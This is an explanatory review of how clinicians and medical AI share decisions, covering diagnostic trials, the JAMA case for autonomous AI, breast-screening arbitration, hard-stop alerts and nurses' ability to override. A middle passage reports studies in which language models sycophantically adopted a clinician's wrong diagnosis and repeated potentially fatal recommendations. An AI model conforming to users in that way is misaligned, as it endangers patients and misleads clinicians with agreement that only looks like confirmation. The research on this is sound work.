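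NEJM cases are also famously difficult. Every patient in them is ill, so a system that suspected a rare disease in everybody would lose no marks for frightening healthy people. The emergency cases are more ordinary, but Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the hospital later admitted all of the patients. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the official diagnosis in 13, so some of the answers used for marking may be wrong.

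Two other systems did well in simulations. Brothers Judd Blog's *Above Average Is Over* (2026) reports that Mira, built by German academics, was about 87% accurate on more than 500 emergency cases, compared with 78% for six doctors. Google's AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses, matched 21 British general practitioners on clinical reasoning across 100 cases.

Physicians still outperform AI in some tests. Google DeepMind compared its "AI co-clinician", which can see and hear patients over video, with doctors in 120 simulated telemedicine visits. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*, experienced doctors did better overall, particularly at spotting critical warning signs and guiding physical examinations. A text-only test leaves out both strengths, because someone has already examined the patient and chosen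 which findings to record.

### The argument for leaving the clinician out

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, and his co-authors reject the usual view that the best care will come from physicians with AI. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

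1. AI already equals or exceeds physicians at cognitive medical tasks, and its lead will grow.
2. When AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, adding a physician lowers accuracy.
3. Requiring physicians to oversee AI in such tasks will therefore make care worse.

Two of the four have commercial interests in the answer. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and that Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The AMA, which took the other side, represents the physicians whose role is in question.

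### Is AI already better at the tasks?

The essay covers gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic diseases. It cites 159 simulated consultations in which AMIE chose appropriate treatment 90% of the time and primary care doctors 37%. It also cites a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of them.

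Little of this evidence comes from the care of real patients. One exception is a 2023 randomised trial of a voice-based AI that adjusted insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. Patients using the AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. This benefit may have come more from how often the AI adjusted the dose than from better judgement about each adjustment.

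The cardiologist Eric Topol replied that the claim of AI superiority "remains unproven" because the studies weren't of real-world medicine. In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel agreed that few of the studies took place in real clinics. He attributed this to a lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment, which leaves hospitals little way to test AI on its own.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician points out that hospitals have spent decades improving measurable steps of care, such as compliance with guidelines, and often found that patients did no better. An AI could likewise produce a better list of diagnoses without improving patients' health. He cites the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, in which the tool improved documentation but did not significantly reduce treatment failure.

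Ranji is right that diagnostic scores can't substitute for patients' outcomes, but the Kenyan trial is weak evidence against the essay. The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. It also tested clinicians who could ignore the AI, and Emanuel and his co-authors could reply that they expect disappointing results from that arrangement.

The age of the models also matters. epocrates reports that the essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. The studies the essay favours also used outdated models. But an old model's win is still informative if newer models are at least as good, whereas its loss is weak evidence about them. The first premise therefore looks stronger for written diagnosis than the older literature suggests. It remains doubtful for consultations that depend on seeing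 or touching the patient.

The AMA mostly questions whether these tasks amount to practicing medicine. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, its chief executive, John Whyte, called medicine an art and asked whether performing a diagnostic test is really practicing it. He also doubted that anyone with chest pain would want to go to an emergency department and have an LLM treat them.

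Neither remark shows that physicians are more accurate. But the AMA's new framework makes the stronger point that physicians have to balance risks and fit decisions to a patient's preferences and goals. Most of the comparisons above score only the diagnosis, so they don't measure how well physicians do this.

### Does adding a clinician lower accuracy?

The essay bases its second premise on work by Vaccaro and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, and on Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial. It gives two reasons for the pattern. One is algorithm aversion, which appears in about 75% of studies of the subject and is strongest among experts. The other is that physicians may lose skill as they rely on AI.

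The studies support the narrower claim that people have so far tended to lower the accuracy of an AI that outperforms them, but they don't establish that this must happen. Most gave participants no chance to learn from their mistakes, and in Goh and colleagues' management trial, physicians did about as well as GPT-4 alone. Results also vary by field. According to epocrates, the essay makes an exception for radiology on the grounds that AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. Yet CheXpert outperformed most of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

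The best evidence that physicians still have something to add comes from a study by Zöller and colleagues in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They analysed more than 40,000 diagnoses that physicians and five language models had made in about 2,100 written cases. ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses* reports that the models missed the correct diagnosis entirely in 34% to 54% of cases, and that individual physicians got 30% to 38% of those missed cases right. Someone who always knew whether to believe the physician or the model could therefore have corrected the model in 10% to 21% of all cases.

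Groups that mixed physicians and models were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models. But the researchers collected the diagnoses separately and combined them by a formula, so no physician saw a model's answer or had the chance to reject a correct one. The study therefore shows that physicians and AI make different mistakes, but not that a physician who makes the final decision can benefit from the difference. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did not benefit from it on average.

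As AI models improve, physicians may be able to correct fewer of their errors. A physician may be able to correct a model that fails on easy cases, but struggle once only the hardest errors remain. Medical Economics describes how this happened in chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and, by 2017, computers alone had overtaken even the best teams of humans and computers.

Chess is an imperfect comparison, because both players see the whole board, whereas a doctor may know things about her patient that the AI does not. Her advantage would shrink if the AI could question and observe patients well itself, but results for Google's co-clinician suggest it can't yet do this as well as experienced doctors.

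### Would patients be better off without the oversight?

Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can also introduce errors. He is right about the arithmetic. At that accuracy, a clinician who corrected 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly rejected 5% of its correct outputs would fix less than one error per 1,000 cases and introduce about 50.

None of the diagnostic systems above was close to 99.9% accurate. MAI-DxO was wrong in about 17% of the NEJM cases, which leaves far more errors to correct. If a physician could correct 30% of those errors, roughly the share in the PNAS study, her overrides would improve overall accuracy as long as she wrongly rejected no more than about 6% of the correct answers. Nobody has measured whether physicians can be that selective with this system, and those who solve only a third of the cases alone may find it hard.

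The conclusion also depends on more than the AI's accuracy. Patients may want someone to answer for a mistake, and hospitals need working procedures for when the AI is unavailable. Emanuel acknowledges that hospitals will still need skilled doctors during power cuts and cyberattacks, and that clinicians must carry out surgery and other physical procedures. The essay's forecast covers only some, perhaps many, workflows by 2030. Even so, Utah is already preparing for autonomous AI care.

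In the first results with real patients, physicians still found things to correct. Between April and November 2025, Google's chatbot AMIE took medical histories from 98 people before urgent primary care appointments in Boston, while physicians watched every conversation. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but they flagged one invented statement and added clinical clarifications in five cases. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes that Google's parent company funded the study and that there was no comparison group. The study therefore can't show whether the corrections prevented harm, or whether physicians would have taken better histories themselves.

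## Which ways of sharing the work lead to better reliance?

In Boston, the AI system AMIE took medical histories first, and the physician followed. A clinic could also have the physician go first, or use the AI only to check her finished plan. The order matters because an answer can influence whoever sees it next, whether physician or AI.

| Arrangement | Steps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The clinician reads the AI's output before forming her own view | She anchors on the output, meaning that she stays too close to it |
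| Clinician first | The clinician records an answer, sees the AI's output, then keeps or revises her answer | She dismisses a correct output, or the AI repeats her answer because it has seen it |
| Both at once | The AI makes suggestions while the clinician is still questioning the patient | An early suggestion steers the questions she asks |
| AI as critic | The clinician completes a plan and the AI comments on it | The AI raises no objection to a faulty plan |
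| AI as second reader | A clinician and the AI each read the case, and other clinicians settle disagreements | Those clinicians overrule the AI when it is right |
| AI sorting cases | The AI scores every case, and the score determines how many clinicians look at it | A case with a wrongly low score gets too little attention |

### AI first or clinician first?

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) tested both orders with 70 US physicians in the winter of 2024–25. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases and used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the physician's. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case and could read the AI's diagnoses and next steps before writing their own. In the clinician-first group, 43 physicians answered using their usual reference sources, pasted in the case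 and their answers, and then had to keep or revise those answers.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual sources only | 75% |
| Clinician first | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Clinicians scored higher with either order than with the usual sources. The AI-first group scored three points higher than the clinician-first group, but this gap could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of clinician-first to 7.6 in favour of AI-first), and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of ten. On the part of the score that covers the final diagnosis and the next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

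That advantage may depend on how good the AI was. GPT-4 alone scored 12 points higher than unaided physicians, so physicians who stayed close to its answers would tend to score well. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order protects patients better when the output is wrong. There is a hint in the results from the clinician-first group, which recorded answers before and after seeing the AI's output. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so roughly one change in five was for the worse.

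There is less evidence on AI-first work with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a pre-consultation chatbot called PreA, looked for signs that physicians had adopted the chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from those of physicians who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if physicians had ignored the chatbot when it was right.

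When a clinician and an AI work at the same time, the AI's suggestions can change which evidence the clinician collects. A doctor who sees "asthma" on the screen in the first minute may never ask about the swollen leg that would point to a blood clot. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested this arrangement in spoken consultations, showing physicians suggestions while they were still forming hypotheses, and reports a sign of overreliance. Experiments with written cases can't detect this harm because every participant receives the same facts.

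### When the AI follows the clinician

Asking the clinician to answer first protects her from anchoring on the AI, but the AI may then anchor on her answer if it sees it. Everett and colleagues told GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view. It still reproduced all three of the physician's diagnoses far more often when it had seen them, as described earlier. Complete overlap in next steps also rose, from 24% of sampled cases to 52%.

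Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect in 61 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models, some at several levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 21 settings. Each model first worked from the case alone, then received the same case with a simulated clinician's notes and an instruction to do its own analysis. One version of the notes came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis. The other left it out and recommended steps that an inexperienced clinician might take.

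The share of AI answers that listed the correct diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points with the expert's notes. Some of that gain is repetition, since the notes contained the diagnosis. With the misleading notes, the share fell by an average of 5.4 points, though it fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and not at all for Gemini 3 Pro at its higher reasoning setting.

Lopez and colleagues also had the simulated clinician argue with the model after it had chosen a diagnosis. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis when the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one when the model was right.

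| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

These figures show how much evidence a model's agreement provides. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree, one of them is right, and the doctor thinks there is a 70% chance that she is. She argues her case, and the model then agrees with her. GPT-4o was almost equally likely to do this whether the clinician was right or wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.03, so she should now be about 71% sure. With GPT-5 using reasoning, the ratio was about 4, so she could raise her estimate to about 90%.

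A second opinion is useful because it could have disagreed with the first. If the AI would have agreed with almost any diagnosis a clinician typed in, its agreement is no evidence that her diagnosis is right, yet on the screen it looks the same as independent confirmation. The conversation may leave her more confident in a wrong diagnosis than she would have been alone. GPT-5's tendency to stick to its answer is also a problem, because with reasoning it rejected most of the correct arguments.

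One simple remedy is to tell the model that the clinician is not confident in her reasoning. When Lopez and colleagues added such a statement in simulations with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the models largely regained the accuracy they had lost to misleading notes and still benefited as much from expert notes. However, the statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous recommendations. The simulations involved no real clinicians, and all three models are older than the best ones available in late 2026.

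For models that readily conform to the clinician's opinion, Lopez and colleagues recommend asking for the AI's diagnoses before typing in one's own. But reading them immediately brings back the risk that the clinician will anchor on them. Software could avoid both problems by having the AI analyse the case in a separate session and hiding its answer until the clinician has recorded hers. Neither team tested that arrangement.

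### AI as critic of a finished plan

An AI critic needs the clinician's plan as input, so it can't be independent in the same way. Miller described an early example in 1983, a program called ATTENDING that critiqued a physician's management plan. Penda's AI Consult works similarly. This approach suits a busy clinic because the clinician does her own reasoning and needs to stop only when the AI flags a problem.

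Its weak point is that the AI may not object to a faulty plan. In Lopez and colleagues' study, expert raters classed the steps in misleading notes by how much harm they could do. In 20 runs per case, GPT-4o, the model that AI Consult used, repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. This fits the audit at Penda, where most of the AI's major safety failures were omissions of this kind. But Lopez and colleagues asked the models for their own recommendations, and a model told to look for faults might repeat fewer of them.

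### AI as second reader

In breast screening, the AI's opinion and the clinician's can be kept separate. In many European programmes, two specialists read every mammogram, and if they disagree about recalling the woman for more tests, further readers decide, a step called arbitration. An AI can replace one of the two specialists without seeing the other's verdict.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used past mammograms from two London centres to compare the original pair of human readers with the first human reader plus a Google AI tool. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases as they would in practice. The analysis covered 45,602 women, with 39 months of follow-up to reveal cancers that the original readers had missed.

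The final results were nearly identical. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two humans, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. Sensitivity looks low only because the researchers also counted cancers found up to three years later.

The AI had flagged many of those later cancers, but the arbitrators usually overruled it. Before arbitration, the human reader and the AI together picked out 32% of the cancers that appeared between screening rounds and 34% of those found at the next round. After arbitration, these figures fell to 9% and 8%. In all, arbitrators overruled 93 correct AI recalls.

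Not all of these overrides were plainly wrong. Experts had marked the cancer's true position for 84 of the 93 women, and for 36 of those 84 the AI had marked the wrong place. A reader who looked there and saw normal tissue had good reason to disagree. In another 24 cases, the AI had correctly marked the cancer and nothing else, and the arbitrators still overrode it.

The published rates imply that, in the AI arrangement, arbitration also spared about 3,900 healthy women a needless recall, but ruled out recall for about 117 women with cancer whom the reader or the AI had flagged. That is about 33 healthy women spared for each cancer missed. If missing a cancer does ten times as much harm as a needless recall, arbitration did more good than harm.

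The AI halved the number of ordinary readings at the two centres but increased arbitrations by 53%, because its readings differed from the human reader's more often than a second human's did. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a larger study, also found fewer readings (46%) but more arbitration readings (60%), with a net 32% reduction in readers' time.

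Radiologists' decisions were less accurate when they reviewed an AI's marks than when they reviewed another radiologist's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists mammograms from 220 women, already marked up by either another radiologist or a commercial AI. The radiologists' final decisions were right 85.0% of the time after a human first reader and 80.8% after the AI, mainly because the AI raised more false alarms.

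The second readers' odds of correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a human colleague. Knowing who the first reader was also raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. But they dismissed 13 correct findings by the AI, and the pooled results suggest that they dismissed none by human colleagues, since the total was also 13. Their greater suspicion of the AI apparently led them to override it more often, both rightly and wrongly.

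### Letting the AI sort the cases

A deferral rule can be based on past accuracy. Suppose that among past scans with very low AI scores, the AI was wrong in 1% and clinicians in 3%. Among scans with middling scores, the AI was wrong in 35% and clinicians in 15%. A sensible rule would accept the AI's answer for scans with very low scores and send those with middling scores to clinicians.

CoDoC, which Google researchers and their colleagues published in 2023, learns such a rule from past cases for which the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis are all known. It doesn't need to alter the AI. In a calculation from existing UK mammogram records, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading with arbitration while missing no more cancers. In a live clinic, clinicians who receive only the difficult cases might perform differently than they did with a mix of easy and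 difficult ones, and the rule would need updating whenever the AI changed.

Everett and colleagues describe work by Wilder and colleagues (2020), who trained a model for detecting the spread of breast cancer to be most accurate where pathologists were weakest. Such a model might be less accurate alone than one trained for overall accuracy but contribute more when paired with a pathologist.

The largest completed trial of using AI to sort cases is MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI in 2021 and 2022. One radiologist read the mammograms that the AI scored as low-risk and two read the high-risk ones, so the AI never decided alone. It also highlighted suspicious areas. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI-supported screening cut radiologists' reading by 44%.

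Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January. The main outcome was interval cancers, which appear after a clear screen and before the next one is due:

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
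| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer presents the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not establish a reduction. It did meet its own goal, which was to rule out an increase of 20% or more. For a method that saves almost half of the reading, that is a strong result.

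Screening with AI was more sensitive, finding 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have surfaced later than that or never. Earlier detection brought treatment forward for any women whose cancers were dangerous, but any whose cancers would never have caused symptoms had treatment they did not need. Results from later screening rounds should help show how common each outcome was.

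MASAI also tested the sorting and the highlighting together, so it can't separate their effects or show how often radiologists wrongly accepted a low score. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and all sites used the same AI system and the same type of mammography machine.

A British trial called EDITH will compare sorting directly with AI as second reader. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), about 30 centres will assign 660,000 women by clinic day to one of these two arrangements or to two human readers. In the sorting arrangement, mammograms with very high AI scores will always go to arbitration, even if the human readers see nothing wrong. Recruitment has started at Cambridge University Hospitals and will continue for three years, according to NHS England's *First women join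 world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. Fiona Gilbert, one of the trial's leaders, told Imperial College London's O'Hare that the arbitration study would help decide what to do when a human considers a case negative and the AI does not.

### Do explanations and warnings reduce wrong acceptance?

Any measure that makes clinicians distrust an AI will reduce how often they accept its incorrect outputs, but it may reduce how often they accept correct ones just as much. A fair test has to include both kinds of output and report the results for each.

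Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians judge an AI's advice. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Some cases included an AI's diagnosis, and some of those also included an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI. Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. A normal AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. A deliberately biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. That 2.2-point difference could easily be chance, so explanations gave no reliable protection against bad advice.

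In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can increase trust, even in incorrect recommendations. An explanation can expose an error only if the clinician notices that the explanation makes no sense. That can be difficult, because a highlighted patch of lung looks much the same whether or not the AI has correctly identified disease there.

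Displaying the AI's confidence could help if the AI were less confident when it was wrong, but language models often aren't. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* gave models misleading hints that appeared to come from an authority. The models' stated confidence then did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so it would not have helped a clinician choose which ones to check. Calculated probabilities may not be enough either. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw one for every finding, and uncertain predictions made them less accurate.

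Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's output does make clinicians less likely to accept wrong outputs, but it also makes them less likely to accept correct ones. In a 2022 study that Everett and colleagues cite, Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the output agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. People seem to defend an answer once they have written it down, which is useful only if they are right more often than the AI when the two disagree.

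AI can still change how sure clinicians feel after they have given a first answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, it was usually because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

A warning on individual outputs looks more promising. Qazi and colleagues, who ran the earlier trial of erroneous advice, randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without two cues. One cue was the model's accuracy on a standard test. The other was a percentage and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three language models from different families. The colours rated the AI's work, rather than the clinician's as in AI Consult.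 Three of the six recommendations contained serious errors.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That average combines cases with sound and flawed advice, so it doesn't show whether the cues also led physicians to reject some good recommendations. If they did, the gain on flawed cases more than offset the loss. If the cues had no effect on the sound cases, they raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. By the same calculation, each error in the earlier trial lowered scores by 28 points, although that trial used an older model.

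The study tested the two cues together, but the traffic light probably had more effect, since a general accuracy figure made almost no difference in Kovach and colleagues' experiment. The light gives a second opinion from three other AIs, and it helps only when they don't share the first AI's mistake. In this study the researchers had inserted the errors on purpose, which may have made them easy for other models to spot. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make it too, and the physician would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

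## What happens when overriding is made harder or easier?

The traffic light in Qazi and colleagues' second trial told physicians more about each output but left them free to ignore it. Hospitals can also change how much effort it takes to disagree:

| What a clinician must do to disagree | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Leave the yellow bell in AI Consult unopened |
| Acknowledge the output | Close a red pop-up |
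| Give a reason | Fill in a box before the order goes through |
| Get permission | Call a pharmacist, physician or supervisor |
| Disagreement is impossible | The software blocks the order, or nobody on the ward can change a score |

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) uses "hard stop" for the last two rows, where the software either prevents an action or requires a third party to override the alert. Other papers use the term more loosely. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, it means any alert that a prescriber must respond to before moving on. Two studies of "hard stops" may therefore have tested alerts that differ greatly in how hard they are to override.

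The North Carolina study also describes a way to add effort without blocking anything. Some hospitals filled in the length of an opioid prescription in advance, typically at three, five or seven days, so a prescriber who wanted a different length had to notice the number and change it. An order drafted by an AI works the same way.

### A trial of a nearly unavoidable stop

The clearest evidence on forced stops comes from a randomised trial of a drug-interaction alert that used a fixed rule and no AI. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the trial, which they and their colleagues ran at two Philadelphia hospitals from August 2006. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin.

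The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered both drugs, as was already the hospital's practice. In the other group, the software blocked the second order and displayed a message that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. The clinician could get past the block by calling the pharmacy, or by entering in the alert window that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems.

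The desired response was for the clinician not to reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group. In the control group, the software recorded 148 occasions when the alert would have appeared, and clinicians gave the desired response on 13.5% of them. After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the hard stop. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

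The monthly safety checks found four patients in the hard-stop group who had gone without a drug they needed:

- One received the antibiotic three days late.
- One, who was critically ill, did not receive the antibiotic as a preventive treatment.
- One received warfarin a day late.
- One received warfarin three days late.

The affected patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The university's ethics board still considered the delays serious enough to end the trial after six of its planned seven months. The board had at first been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether the trial was ethical, since the control group would miss out.

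Only 52 patients in that group had triggered an alert, and the hard stop delayed or prevented needed treatment for four of them, about one in 13. The trial shows that a hard stop can change prescribing dramatically, but not whether patients were better off, because nobody counted how many bleeds it prevented. The main measure can't settle this either, since it also counted as a success any case where a clinician gave up on a drug the patient needed.

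A block makes every override harder, so it tends to reduce correct overrides as well as wrong ones. A doctor who has a good reason to override but six other patients waiting may decide not to make the phone call the block requires.

Even this unusually well-founded alert had legitimate exceptions. Penn Medicine, the health system that ran the trial, quotes Strom as saying the interaction is one of the very few "that have been shown to matter". Yet he estimated that about 300 patients a year received both drugs there, sometimes with good reason, as in some people with HIV. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call.

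In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom said that hard alerts should be used "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example was prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Few AI outputs come close to that standard. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, so forcing them to treat every flagged patient would probably lead to a lot of needless treatment.

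Forced stops can work without provoking much resentment if they are rare. TechTarget reports that in one study reviewed by Powers and colleagues, clinicians readily accepted the stops, probably because they seldom saw them. The reviewers still urged hospitals to test such alerts with the people who will use them and to check for harm.

### Required clicks and required reasons

Making clinicians acknowledge an alert is a milder measure, and the evidence for it is mixed. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found support from randomised trials only for alerts that interrupt the clinician. All its studies of passive alerts also reported benefits, but none was randomised. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians responded far more often to interruptive prompts about helping patients quit smoking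 than to passive ones. Postponing a prompt saved no time over completing it, partly because the prompt reappeared later.

Clinicians can acknowledge an alert without changing their plan. Penda's clinicians had to acknowledge red alerts from the start, but they began to resolve more of them only after the coaching and technical fixes, neither of which made overriding harder.

Asking clinicians to give a reason for an override could make them reconsider, because they may notice that they have no good one. It also leaves a record, though a busy clinician may pick whichever reason closes the box fastest. If the reason is "will monitor", the log doesn't show whether anyone did, but a reviewer can look for a blood test in the following days. The reviewer can also check "patient has taken both before" against the pharmacy record, but has no way to check "clinical judgement".

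In Strom's trial, clinicians could avoid a phone call by entering pneumonia as their reason for overriding, but they did so for only seven of the 194 alerts. This small test suggests that clinicians don't readily abuse an easy excuse. The option may even have been too narrow, since one of the four patients missed a preventive course of the antibiotic.

### When nurses need permission

Physicians can usually overrule software on their own authority, but nurses may not be able to. When Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill on overriding AI, he told a Senate committee that he had heard from nurses who could not override software "without the permission of a supervisor who is three floors away", according to MeriTalk. He did not name a hospital, but nurses elsewhere have described similar situations.

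Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report from June 2023 about Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert indicated that one of her patients had sepsis. Beebe was sure it was wrong and had not allowed for his leukaemia. She said she needed a physician's approval to override it and could face discipline if she was wrong, so she drew his blood. The test was negative for sepsis.

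UC Davis replied that its sepsis protocols are recommended, not required, and that it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care". It said a nurse who disagrees should use her judgement and contact the physician. This is more permissive than the rule Beebe described, but overriding still involves a call. Staff act on the rule they believe applies, so a hospital whose policy allows overrides may still see few of them.

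The negative test does not prove that the rule was bad. Leukaemia and its treatment weaken the immune system, so untreated sepsis would have been especially dangerous for this patient. As with the biopsy threshold, a blood test can be worth doing even when sepsis is unlikely, so following the protocol could have been justified even if Beebe was right about the diagnosis.

A case in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* shows how an alert can reach a clinician as an order from a colleague. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, was receiving an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the system flagged sepsis. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and refused, because her failing kidneys could not clear the extra fluid, which might end up in her lungs. A physician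 who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

The woman may well have had sepsis. Hart objected to the treatment attached to the alert, so a button for rejecting the alert would have misrecorded his objection. He also needed someone with the authority to change the plan, and a physician happened to be within earshot. A rule that requires permission to override is much safer if the hospital guarantees that someone will answer within minutes.

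Surveys by National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, suggest these are not isolated cases. Becker's reports that in one survey, 24% of 1,042 nurses said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were against patients' interests. Of those nurses, 17% could override the algorithm, 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31% could not override it at all. The last two groups together make up about 16% of everyone surveyed.

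In a 2024 National Nurses United survey of more than 2,300 members, 40% of nurses at facilities that use scores to predict outcomes, complications or readiness for discharge said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgement. This does little harm if nurses can still act against the prediction. Staffing scores are different because the hospital uses them directly to decide how many hours of nursing a patient will need. Half of the nurses surveyed worked for employers that calculate such scores, and 69% of those nurses said the scores did not match their own assessments.

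The union campaigns against the current use of AI in hospitals, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Its figures are therefore a poor guide to how common permission rules are nationally. They also don't show whether the nurses or the software was right more often.

### What hospital guidance asks for

The main US guidance is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. It covers governance, monitoring, incident reporting and training but sets no rule on overrides, including who may make them. It recommends that hospitals check tools more often if the tools inform clinical decisions, and that they log unsafe recommendations and near misses in their existing safety systems.

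Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) point out in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance leaves many details to hospitals and was not a condition of accreditation. They also doubt that small hospitals can afford the monitoring, and nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. In June the Joint Commission (2026) added a voluntary certification that assesses how an organisation manages AI, not whether any particular product works. In late July, Hackensack Meridian Health, which has 18 hospitals in New Jersey, became the first organisation to earn it, according to TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*.

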